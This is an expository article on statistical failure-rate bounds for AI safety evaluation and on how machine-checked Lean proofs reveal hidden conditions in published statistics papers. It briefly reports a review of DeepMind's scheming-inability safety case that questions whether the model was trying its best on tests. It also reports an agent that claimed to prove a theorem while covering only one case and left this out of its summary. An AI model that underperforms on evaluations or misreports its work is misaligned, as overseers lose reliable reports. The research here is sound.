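# Unstated assumptions in statistical safety guarantees for AI, and what machine-checked proofs reveal about them

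## What a statistical safety guarantee says and what a proof assistant checks

A statistical safety guarantee is a theorem that limits how often an AI system fails, or how often a predictor errs, with a stated probability and under stated conditions. Engineers use such theorems to draw conclusions about untested inputs from tested ones. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Published proofs in statistics often replace several conditions with a phrase such as "under regularity conditions", but a proof assistant rejects any step that depends on those conditions until someone writes them out.

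The failure rate is the probability that a system gives an unacceptable output on an input drawn from a specified population. The target population is the set of inputs and circumstances that the guarantee is about, usually those encountered in deployment. A side condition is any hypothesis required for a theorem, or one step of its proof, to hold.

### An evaluation is a sample

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as an experiment and the benchmark score as a noisy estimate of some quantity in a wider population, rather than a direct measurement. When a model picks its words at random, as chatbots normally do, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

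*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety claim is nearly always about the wider population, because models are deployed to handle prompts beyond those in the test.

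### One thousand prompts, no harmful answers

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from the target population and gives each one to a model. A reliable judge labels every answer harmful or harmless and finds none harmful. What can the evaluator conclude about the model's failure rate p?

It does not follow that p is zero. If p were 0.1%, a clean run would still happen about 37% of the time. If p were 1%, a clean run would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, so a rate that high is hard to believe. The exact bound draws the line between these cases at a chosen level. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all 1,000 pass with probability (1 − p)^1000. Set that equal to 5% and solve:

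(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0030

The evaluator can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.30%. After n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". A rate of 0.30% would still mean about 3,000 harmful answers over a million queries.

The bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers runs with failures in them. With one harmful answer in 1,000, for instance, the ceiling is about 0.47%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies the bound to language models that grade other models' answers, gives a short proof. Let D(k | p) be the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is p. D falls as p rises, since a system that fails more often is less likely to produce so few failures. The ceiling is the largest p for which D(k | p) is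 at least 5%. If the true rate p is above the ceiling, then the observed count k must be one for which D(k | p) is under 5%. By the definition of D, such counts occur at most 5% of the time, so the ceiling falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

Before any prompts are drawn, the procedure in this argument has at most a 5% chance of producing a ceiling that is too low. Once the prompts are drawn, the failure rate is either under 0.30% or not, and the theorem gives no probability that it is.

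The calculation depends on two unstated assumptions. Multiplying 1 − p by itself 1,000 times requires that the outcomes be independent, meaning that knowing some results does not change the probabilities of the others. Using the same p each time requires that every prompt come from the same population. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies controllers trained by trial and error, states both requirements and meets them by drawing a fresh starting state and fresh noise for every test episode. An evaluator using prompts collected from the internet cannot control the sampling in this way.

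Published bounds may be one-sided or two-sided, which can confuse readers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the permitted 5% between a lower and an upper limit. For the same run of 1,000 with no failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%, which is as valid as the one-sided figure.

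A cruder route uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2000) ≈ 0.039

or about 3.9 percentage points. The observed rate was zero, so Hoeffding's ceiling on the failure rate is 3.9%, about thirteen times the exact one. To bring it down to 0.30% the evaluator would need roughly 167,000 clean prompts. The inequality pays this price for its generality. It covers any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit, and it allows for the worst case, in which results scatter widely around one half. Pass/fail results with no failures are about as far from that case as data can get. *COIN* (2025), a method for choosing which of a model's answers to release, offers both ceilings side by side.

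### Three kinds of guarantee and where the randomness lies

Hoeffding's inequality is a concentration inequality. A concentration inequality bounds how far an average, or another function of random data, is likely to fall from its expected value. The probability is over the draw of the data.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε." Here δ bounds the probability that the evaluator drew a misleading sample, and ε bounds the probability of an error on a future input. The 1,000-prompt result is a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.003.

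Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. It turns any predictor's scores into prediction sets, such as short lists of possible diagnoses, that contain the truth at a chosen rate. The user sets aside some labelled examples for calibration, scores how badly the predictor did on each, and uses a high quantile of those scores as the cut-off for including an answer in the set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) states that, for independent draws from one distribution, coverage (the probability that the set contains the true answer) is at least the chosen rate, 1 − α. With n calibration examples and suitable tie-breaking, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so 500 examples and a 90% target put it between 90% and 90.2%. The proof relies on a symmetry between the calibration examples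 and the new one.

That probability is a single average over the calibration examples and the test example together, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks next to a PAC guarantee. A hospital with a particular calibration set may get less than 90%, and so may a particular group of patients. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simplest version tends to fall short of the target on hard subgroups and exceed it on easy ones.

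For a language model, one must also choose what to sample, because the outputs are random even when the prompt is fixed. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt and bound the chance that the model's sampling produces a harmful reply. Earlier work they cite draws prompts at random instead. A thousand harmless replies to one prompt and one harmless reply to each of a thousand prompts give the same 0.30% bound, but the first bound applies only to that one prompt.

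### Showing that a failure exists and claiming that it is rare

One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, no matter how the tester found it or how many attempts it took.

Nazeri and colleagues build a method on this fact. A model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the model supplies the probability of each branch. Their algorithm steers the search towards branches likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. That sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because it leaves out any harmful branches the search missed. It is therefore a valid lower bound however biased the search is. The bound requires correct token probabilities and a trustworthy judge of what is harmful, but not independent samples, and it has no confidence level. Ordinary sampling did much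 worse in their example. With the model's randomness set to 0.7, it found no harmful replies, so the Clopper–Pearson lower limit stayed at zero.

But a biased search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, so supporting a claim that failures are rare requires knowing how the tester chose where to look. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem with Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals undetected. The reviewers objected that the tests recorded behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim was about the absence of a capability. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best.

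Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can deliver comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because its inputs and outputs are effectively unbounded. This is right if "assurance" means that failures never happen, but it doesn't follow that testing can't show failures to be rare. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), is the same whether there are ten thousand possible prompts or infinitely many. The bound does require random draws from a specified population, and it is far from obvious that anyone can specify one for an open-ended system. The level of safety that some industries expect would also take a great many trials to support. Navaie mentions, as an analogy rather than a target, the aviation standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.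 To support a rate of one in a billion by testing alone, at 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about three billion clean trials.

Existence claims are also limited because a test shows only what a model did on that test, which may not be what people fear. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

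### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and they must give every notion in a theorem an exact formal meaning before they can state the theorem. The formal statement lists the theorem's named hypotheses, then its conclusion. Anyone who uses the theorem in a later proof must either prove each hypothesis or list it as a hypothesis of the new theorem, where readers can see it. Coretto (2026) points out in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that Lean has no equivalent of "by the usual argument".

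Lean's kernel is the part that accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), put it at about 8,000 lines of code. It is deliberately small because it is the only part that has to be right. A mathematician, an automated search or a language model can produce the proof by any method, however unreliable. Anyone worried about a bug in the kernel can also check the proof with other, independently written kernels.

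The kernel contains almost no mathematics. The mathematics is in libraries of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already checked. Mathlib, the largest library, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026. A proof about test results can use probability theory from Mathlib, but it must satisfy the hypotheses of each theorem it uses.

An author can get around this discipline in two ways, both of which leave a trace. The command "sorry" fills a gap in a proof without an argument, so that the author can return to it later. The file still compiles, with a warning. The other way is to declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. A false axiom can make false theorems provable. Lean's manual page *Axioms* declares one and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. Neither device has to appear among a theorem's hypotheses, so reading the formal statement is not enough to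 detect them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows its marks of success even when a theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a "sorry". The command "#print axioms" lists everything a theorem relies on without proof, directly or through earlier results. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters for statistics because Coretto reports that StatLean, a library that includes conformal prediction, declares forty-four axioms, most of them standard results that it states without proof.

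### How a phrase becomes four hypotheses

Proofs in probability often need to swap a limit and an average, and they often justify the swap only with the phrase "by dominated convergence". The swap can fail. Suppose the inputs are the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the nth loss equals n on inputs below 1/n and zero everywhere else. Every loss has an average of 1, so the limit of the averages is 1. But for any particular input, the losses are all zero from some n onward, so the limiting loss is zero and its average is also zero.

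The dominated convergence theorem rules such cases out. In Mathlib's *The dominated convergence theorem*, a user who wants the swap has to name a ceiling function, "bound", and then prove four things:

- F_measurable: every function in the sequence is measurable, which allows probabilities to be assigned to its values.
- bound_integrable: the ceiling function has a finite average.
- h_bound: every function in the sequence stays under the ceiling in absolute value, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.
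- h_lim: the sequence converges to the claimed limit, again except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

The sequence of growing losses fails the `bound_integrable` condition. Any ceiling on all the losses has to grow roughly like 1/x near zero, and the average of 1/x is infinite. An author could write the three words on paper and move on, but Lean does not accept the proof, and its error message shows which condition is missing.

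However, the conditions on the list may not all be necessary. The prose version in MathWorld's *Lebesgue's Dominated Convergence Theorem* also assumes that the limit is measurable, which Mathlib's version does not require. Mathlib's own list was longer until a contributor shortened it in mathlib's *refactor(measure_theory/integral/bochner): remove superfluous hypothesis*. The kernel had correctly accepted the longer version, because that theorem was also true. Checking a formal proof establishes that the listed conditions are sufficient for the conclusion, but not that all of them are necessary.

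### The kernel certifies an "if"

The main limitation, as Coretto writes, is that "what the kernel certifies is a conditional," meaning that the conclusion follows if the hypotheses hold. The kernel does not check whether the hypotheses are reasonable, so a theorem that assumes far too much still passes. It also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

For the 1,000 prompts, a formal theorem would assume that the outcomes are measurable and independent, and that each is a failure with the same probability p. It would conclude that the computed ceiling is at least p with probability at least 95%. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but it can't check how someone collected the prompts. Suppose an evaluator wrote one prompt and paraphrased it 999 times, and the model handles either all the versions well or all of them badly. The proof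 still compiles, but the theorem doesn't apply to this test because the outcomes aren't independent. The evaluator has in effect made one observation, and if it isn't a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05, or 95%.

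## What counts as a hidden condition, and how often one is found

The evaluator who paraphrased one prompt 999 times violated a condition listed in the formal theorem, so anyone could catch the mistake by comparing the test with the hypotheses. A hidden condition is a side condition missing from the published statement, so a reader can check every printed hypothesis and still apply the theorem where it fails. Many hidden conditions are so ordinary that readers assume them without noticing, but in a few cases the omission makes the printed theorem false.

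### Five kinds of gap

The number of hidden conditions in a paper depends on what one counts. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) offers a classification that separates faults in a paper from faults in its translation. The program it describes, also called KAPPA, uses language-model agents to translate a statistics paper's proofs into Lean and check them result by result. She and Wang first tried it on short papers they had written with planted errors. Three of the five examples below come from one of these papers, about the sample variance s² of n numbers (the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by n − 1). The other two come from KAPPA's run on a published paper about heavy-tailed distributions.

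- A condition or case that readers would supply. Samuelson's inequality limits how far one observation can lie from the mean: |xᵢ − x̄| ≤ (n − 1)s/√n. The planted proof divides by s, which is impossible when all the numbers are equal. But then both sides are zero and the inequality holds. KAPPA fills in such steps and does not count them against the paper.
- A condition that the result needs and nobody stated. The paper on heavy tails defines a class of random variables that are positive with probability 1. A lemma meant to characterize the class leaves that requirement out, so a variable that always equals zero passes the lemma's test and fails the definition.
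- A failed proof step under a true theorem. If all n numbers lie between −1 and 1, then s² ≤ 2. This is true, but the planted proof claims on the way that s² is at most the average of the squared numbers. For the two numbers 1 and −1, s² is 2 and the average of the squares is 1.
- A false theorem. The claim about the average of the squares is also a lemma in its own right, and the same two numbers refute it.
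- A defect of the translation only. In an agent's first draft of one proposition from the heavy-tails paper, a step was false only because of the domain the agent had chosen. A second agent rejected the draft.

She and Wang also have classes for theorems that leave out a case and for ambiguous wording. One planted lemma is that p(1 − p)/n > 0 for every p in "the unit interval", which is true only if that phrase means the interval without its endpoints.

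These classes overlap. A lemma that lacks a needed hypothesis is also false as stated. The answer key that She and Wang wrote before their runs lists two acceptable classes for one planted error, and KAPPA classified the s² ≤ 2 result differently in two runs. Whether a paper contains "an error" or "a missing assumption" is therefore partly a matter of convention, and counts from different projects cannot be combined into a single rate.

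### Three published papers, checked in their uncorrected versions

For each numbered result, one KAPPA agent drafts a Lean statement and another compares it with the printed text before anyone tries to prove it. KAPPA then records a fingerprint of the statement to make later changes visible. A third agent has to follow the paper's own proof, because an agent free to use any argument might prove the theorem another way and miss a flaw in the printed proof. If a step has no valid justification, the agent leaves a gap there and continues, and another agent tries to build a counterexample. KAPPA records a problem only after a second agent has confirmed it. Results that the paper cites from elsewhere become named hypotheses of the Lean theorem.

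She and Wang then chose three published papers whose authors had later issued corrections, and ran KAPPA on the uncorrected versions. Each run had access to the paper but not to the correction or the internet. A search of the agents' transcripts found no sign that they had seen the answers. The models' training data ran to June 2026, so it could still have included two of the corrections. The third correction was posted in September 2026, too late to be in that data.

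The paper by Henzi and Ziegel tests whether one forecaster is better than another. It uses e-values, quantities whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, so that a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. One proposition in the paper states that this limit holds even if the user watches the results arrive and decides when to stop, but this is false for forecasts made two or more steps ahead. In KAPPA's counterexample, a single fair coin flip determines the outcomes at both times 3 and 4. A user who stops at time 3 after tails and at time 4 after heads gets an average e-value of 5/4. Rejecting the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 limits the false alarm rate to 5% if the average is at most 1, but with an average of 5/4 the same argument only limits it to 6.25%.

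The mistake was in one line of the proof, which assumes that the average of the e-value, given everything known at the time, is at most 1. The e-value is itself known by then, so the assumption would mean that it never exceeds 1. KAPPA suggested the same repair that the authors had published, reading off the e-value a fixed number of steps after stopping.

Arab, Lando and Oliveira's paper on heavy tails proves that, for certain kinds of loss, spreading a stake over several independent risks is more dangerous than holding one. The theorem is true, but its proof contains an error. It drops a term that is never positive and treats what remains as a lower bound on a probability, when dropping such a term can only give an upper bound. At a threshold of zero, the supposed lower bound equals 2, though a probability cannot exceed 1. KAPPA found this error and proposed a shorter repair than the authors'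 own. It also recorded problems in seven other results that the published correction does not mention. Two are theorems that are false as printed, and most of the rest lack a condition at the edge of a definition. She and Wang checked all seven by hand and agreed with KAPPA. None of the seven problems affects the paper's main result.

The third paper, by Livingstone and colleagues, is about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution by simulating a moving particle. A theorem in it gives conditions under which the method does not converge at a geometric rate. A corollary, which the authors call "a direct consequence", applies the theorem to a family of distributions in which a number β controls how fast the tails fall off. It covers every β above 2. One of the theorem's conditions compares the gradient at two points, one twice as far out as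 the other. For this family the gradient grows like distance to the power β − 1, so doubling the distance multiplies it by 2^(β−1), and the condition comes down to

2^(β−1) ≥ 3, or β ≥ log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585.

KAPPA proved in Lean that the condition fails for every β between 2 and log₂ 6 and holds for every β from log₂ 6 upward. The authors' correction, posted seven years after the paper, gives the same range. They repaired the theorem by comparing points whose distances differ by a factor of three. The requirement then becomes 3^(β−1) ≥ 3, which every β above 2 meets, so the corollary still holds.

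The paper states the gradient condition but then applies the theorem in a range where the condition fails. Testing a model on 999 paraphrases of one prompt is the same kind of mistake. A lemma in the same paper does have a hidden condition in the strict sense, because its proof uses the gradient condition but its statement does not mention it. The omission is harmless, since the lemma's conclusion follows without the condition.

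KAPPA examined 23 results across the three papers and recorded problems in 13, more than half. Three of the 13 are false as printed, four lack a hypothesis, and six have a proof step that fails, although the conclusion may well be true. But She and Wang picked these papers because they contained errors, and in the third paper they checked only the results around the known error. Nine of the 13 problems go beyond the published corrections. These nine are better evidence about ordinary papers, because nobody selected the papers because of them.

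### What a language model misses on its own

She and Wang also gave the same three papers directly to one of KAPPA's models, once as an agent with access to Lean and once as a chatbot without it. Both found every published error. KAPPA classified all 23 results correctly, the agent 20, and the chatbot 21, so access to Lean did not by itself make the model more accurate.

The bigger difference was in the support for the verdicts. Six of the agent's 23 verdicts relied on an assumption it did not mention, on a theorem narrower than the printed one, or on no Lean proof at all. For example, it reported proving a theorem of Henzi and Ziegel's, but its file covered only one of the theorem's two cases, and its summary did not mention the restriction. None of KAPPA's verdicts had these faults. Language-model agents graded the verdicts by written rules, and She and Wang checked the grading. KAPPA's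 first checks of these papers, however, cost between $36 and $65 each and took two to three hours.

### Textbook theorems and research papers

Results that generations of students have read hold up well under machine checking. Coretto formalized five classic results of statistical theory, from the consistency of maximum likelihood to an error bound for the LASSO, a method for regression with many variables. The proofs used 32 conditions with mathematical content, plus three that came only from how Lean encodes the mathematics. The sources state 22 of the 32 and presuppose another nine without stating them. The last is a real gap, where a law of large numbers is applied at a point that depends on the data. The theorem is still true, and the repair is well known.

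A presupposed condition can be substantial. For the normal distribution, the source takes for granted that a certain formula gives the maximum of the likelihood. Proving this takes a separate argument, which Coretto did not formalize. Coretto used AI tools to draft the classification and then checked it. He presents the counts as a description of this one project.

A larger project had a similar result. According to Coretto, Wei and colleagues traced every hypothesis of five main theorems in asymptotic statistics to a page of a standard textbook. In one case, though, two restrictions appeared only in the opening sentence of the proof, so a reader who relied on the theorem's displayed statement would miss both.

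Research papers do less well, though the amount of trouble varies. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) reports the formalization of 11 papers in economics and computation, seven of them Garg's own and four classics of the field. Garg found no "fatal" mistakes, but several small, fixable ones. One theorem about online ratings claims that a variance strictly decreases. This holds only if a product's quality q, the probability that a buyer rates it well, is strictly between 0 and 1. If q is 0 or 1, every rating is the same and the variance is already zero. In another paper, which Garg's agents had only partly formalized, a printed bound seems to lack a factor of 2. The corrected bound still supports the paper's conclusion.

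Garg's record may look cleaner than it is, for two reasons. Language-model agents wrote the Lean statements, and by June 2026 people had reviewed only 10 of the 203 statements in the 11 papers, all in a single paper. Garg also left at least one paper out of the 11 because the model could not complete some of its proof steps. Papers with the vaguest proofs are the most likely to drop out this way.

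*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a similar tool that stops to ask a paper's author what a statement means and how to repair it. Its developers ran it on three of their own papers. In a paper on optimal transport, all 12 results held as printed. In one on neural causal models, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and two minor results could not be repaired. In the third, on estimating the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. Most of these failures came from two faulty results on which the others depended.

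One of those two is a formula for the treatment effect. The paper assumes that, among people with the same observed characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how each person would respond. The proof needs this to hold among people who also share the same unobserved noise, a hidden condition that does not follow from the stated assumption. The tool built an example that meets every printed assumption, in which the formula gives an effect of 3/2 and the true effect is 3/4. More data would not fix the error, because the formula converges to the wrong number.

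An error bound in the same paper requires bounded variance, which the paper's assumptions do not guarantee. In the tool's counterexample, the estimator's error shrinks like n^(−2/15), while the stated bound shrinks faster, like n^(−1/5). The probability that the bound holds therefore falls to zero as the sample grows.

A very long proof gives more room for such slips. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) formalized one component of its proof, which shows that a test catches provers whose answers do not come from a polynomial. The printed theorem requires k ≥ md, where m is the number of variables, d limits the polynomial's degree and k is a sampling parameter. But a step that uses a Chernoff bound, a concentration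 inequality for sums of independent quantities, needs k ≥ 400md. Lu and colleagues call the printed condition a typographical error. They also had to add k > 0, since the printed condition allows k = 0 when d = 0.

The project produced 25 notes on places where the formal and printed proofs disagreed at first. Some of these disagreements came from errors in the formalization, and others from errors in the paper, such as a coefficient of 40 that should have been 42, or a substitution that left out a square-root error term. With the two conditions corrected, the theorem's conclusion and final error bound did not change.

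Sometimes a formalization reveals nothing to correct. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, formalized their main bounds on how quickly a classifier with many labels can learn, and no statement changed. They had stated their measurability assumption at the start. However, the formalization assumes several imported results, omits the final calculation of the headline rate, and does not cover an extension added later. Li and colleagues also published the text and the formalization together, so they could have added any condition they discovered to the text before readers saw it.

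### Errors in AI papers at large

The formalization projects cover a few dozen papers. Checking a much larger sample means relying on a language model's reading instead of proofs. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and tables that contradict the text, in 2,500 random papers from three leading AI venues. A second pass by the same model removed likely false alarms. The remaining mistakes averaged 4.66 per paper, and 99.2% of papers had at least one. About 54% of the mistakes were mathematical.

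To test the checker, the researchers examined all 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had already flagged something serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. In a separate test, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

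The count of mistakes also differs from a count of hidden conditions. It includes wrong cross-references and miscopied numbers, which have nothing to do with a theorem's hypotheses. It probably leaves out most conditions that readers would supply, because omitting them is not an objective mistake. Some false alarms came from the software that converted the PDFs to text. In one case it lost a square root sign, and the checker then flagged a correct concentration bound.

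The survey's researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. One is a hidden condition in a 2020 paper on control. The proof uses the ratio of the probability densities of two policies, one that always picks a particular action and one that picks actions at random from a continuous range. The first policy has no density, so the ratio does not exist. According to Bianchi and colleagues, this invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

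### How far the numbers go

Nearly every project that formalized research papers found at least one condition or step missing from the printed text. This suggests that a long proof in a research paper usually has some gap, if we count gaps that any reader would fill. False main theorems are much rarer in these samples.

A percentage for how often hidden conditions are found would be hard to defend, because the studies counted different things. *PaperFormalizer* revised 20 of the 48 results in its three papers, and She and Wang's tool recorded problems in 13 of 23. Garg counted papers, Coretto counted conditions, and Bianchi and colleagues counted flags raised by a model. Only Bianchi and colleagues drew a random sample. The other researchers picked their own papers, famous papers, or papers with known errors, and often papers that Lean's library could handle.

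Even if Garg's 11 papers were a random sample of the field, they would be too few to estimate the rate of fatal errors precisely. With no fatal error among the 11, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of papers with one is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. She and Wang make the same point about their own work, where 42 results in seven papers are too few to estimate an error rate.

None of these projects aimed to audit the PAC, conformal or concentration guarantees that AI evaluators rely on. The closest are Li and colleagues' PAC theorem and Zhang and colleagues' formalization of tools from learning theory. Coretto reports that in Zhang and colleagues' work, the formal version of one textbook error bound includes two extra hypotheses: a certain maximum must have a finite average, and a certain set must not be empty.

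A guess about the rest could go either way. The proof of the Clopper–Pearson bound takes a few lines and many people have read it, so it probably resembles Coretto's classics. A new conformal method with a 30-page appendix is more like the papers that needed repairs.

### Whether the gaps matter

Many people who formalize proofs think that most of these gaps are harmless. Manuel Eberl, who works with the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in an email exchange with Paulson and colleagues that almost any formalization of a serious proof will uncover mistakes or missing cases. He added that most are easy to fix, and that people often reply that they are "not really mistakes". *PaperFormalizer* also states that such gaps usually leave the main conclusions intact. Garg worries that the field would be overwhelmed with errata if every gap called for a published correction.

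Most gaps are harmless, and the counts above support this. Omitting a sentence about s = 0 does not make Samuelson's inequality any worse. But whether a gap is harmless depends on who is using the theorem. A researcher proving a theorem about ratings can ignore a product that every buyer likes. A safety evaluator who sees 1,000 harmless answers in a row has data with no variance, so a condition like 0 < q < 1 may exclude the case the evaluator hopes for.

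There are also too many exceptions to dismiss. The treatment-effect formula was wrong by a factor of two, and the control paper lost most of its theory. Lu and colleagues describe a larger case, in which a gap in the analysis of an earlier version of their test affected four later results, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE. Researchers had to devise a weaker test to recover two of them. Eberl also pointed to a published proof that had no easy repair, and the solution was to prove a stronger theorem by a much more complicated argument.

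The size of a correction also doesn't show how much it matters. Adding k > 0 is a smaller change than replacing k ≥ md with k ≥ 400md, but it matters more. The theorem limits how often the provers' answers can disagree, and its error bound is 100,000k²m⁴ times a sum that includes exp(−k/(2,560,000m²)). For any positive k below 400md, that bound is greater than 1 unless d is more than about 70,000 times m. A bound above 1 on a probability is useless, so users lose almost nothing from the stricter condition. At k = 0, however, the bound is zero, and the theorem as printed would imply that the provers' answers never disagree, even if the provers sometimes fail the test.

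## Measurability in learning bounds

The bound for a clean run of 1,000 prompts applies to one model, fixed before the test. Suppose a developer tries a family of safety filters on the same labelled prompts and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality covers each filter separately, but picking the best scorer favours filters that got lucky on those prompts. A learning bound therefore limits the gap between observed and true error for every filter in the family at once. Its proof uses the probability that at least one filter has a large gap, and for some infinite families that probability isn't defined.

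### VC dimension

A hypothesis is a rule that labels every input 0 or 1, and a hypothesis class is a set of such rules. A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. One example is the class of filters that flag a prompt when its risk score exceeds some threshold. This class shatters a single prompt, since some thresholds flag it and others pass it. It can't shatter two prompts, because no threshold flags the lower-scoring one and passes the higher-scoring one. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds.

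A class is PAC learnable if some learning rule, given enough independent examples, returns a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any distribution of examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a result known as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. In the theorem's usual strong form, a finite VC dimension also guarantees that any rule that minimizes the error on the training examples PAC learns the class.

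Finite VC dimension helps because it limits how many labellings the class can produce. By Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways once m exceeds d + 1. The threshold filters can label 1,000 prompts whose scores all differ in only 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible ways.

### The double-sample proof

The proof that finite dimension is enough compares the training sample with a second, imaginary one. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, present it as follows for a sample S of m independent examples.

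1. Let U be the largest gap, over all hypotheses in the class, between true error and error on S. By Markov's inequality, the chance that U reaches ε is at most the average of U divided by ε. It is enough to show that this average is small.
2. Draw a second sample T of m fresh examples. A hypothesis's true error is its average error on T. The average of U is therefore at most the average of V, the largest gap between error on T and error on S. The unknown true error has now dropped out.
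3. All 2m examples are independent and come from the same distribution, so swapping the first example of S with the first of T leaves the average of V unchanged. The same goes for every other pair. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it.
4. Now hold the 2m examples fixed, so that only the coins are random. Hypotheses that label these examples identically have the same gap, so only finitely many cases remain, at most π(2m), the largest number of labellings the class can give to 2m inputs. For each case, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above ρ to 2·exp(−mρ²/2). The chance that any case exceeds ρ is at most π(2m) times that.
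5. Turning this back into a bound on the average gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

largest gap ≤ (6 + 2√(ln π(2m))) / (δ√(2m))

By Sauer's lemma, ln π(2m) grows only about as fast as d·ln m, so the bound shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but slowly. For a class of dimension 1, a million examples and 95% confidence, it is still about 20 percentage points. Sharper versions exist, but Krapp and Wirth were interested in the conditions under which the bound holds, not its constants.

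The counting in step 4 is safe because it involves finitely many cases, but steps 1 and 2 assume without proof that the averages of U and V exist.

### An event without a probability

Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. Any countable union of measurable sets is measurable, but an uncountable union may not be. The event "some hypothesis has a gap above ε" is a union with one piece for each hypothesis. If the class has a hypothesis for every real number, this union is uncountable, so it may not be measurable even when every piece is.

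*Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) gives a severe example of this problem. The example assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. The hypothesis implies that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be reordered so that each has only countably many before it. The class in the example contains the whole interval and, for each number r, the set of numbers before r in the new order. Every set in the class is measurable, and the VC dimension is 1 because the sets are nested.

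Let the correct label be 1 everywhere, and draw training examples uniformly. A learner finds the example that comes last in the new order, and gives label 1 to that number and everything before it. It makes no mistakes on the training examples. But it gives label 1 to only countably many numbers, which together have probability zero, so its true error is 100% however many examples it sees. (As printed, Ben-David's rule leaves out the last example itself. Moving to the next set in the class fixes this.)

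A common variant of the double-sample proof bounds the probability that some hypothesis is perfect on the training sample S and bad on the fresh sample T. With one training example x and one fresh example y, this event is "x comes before y". For any fixed y, only countably many x come before it, so the chance is 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many y come after it, so the chance is 1. If the event had a probability, averaging over x first and averaging over y first would give the same result. They give 0 and 1, so the event has no probability.

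Ben-David's class refutes the strong form of the theorem, in which every rule that minimizes training error succeeds. It leaves open whether some other rule could learn the class. Ben-David notes that Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed measurability in their original proof. Much of the later literature, he adds, omits this assumption, which can make the theorem false.

### Well-behaved classes

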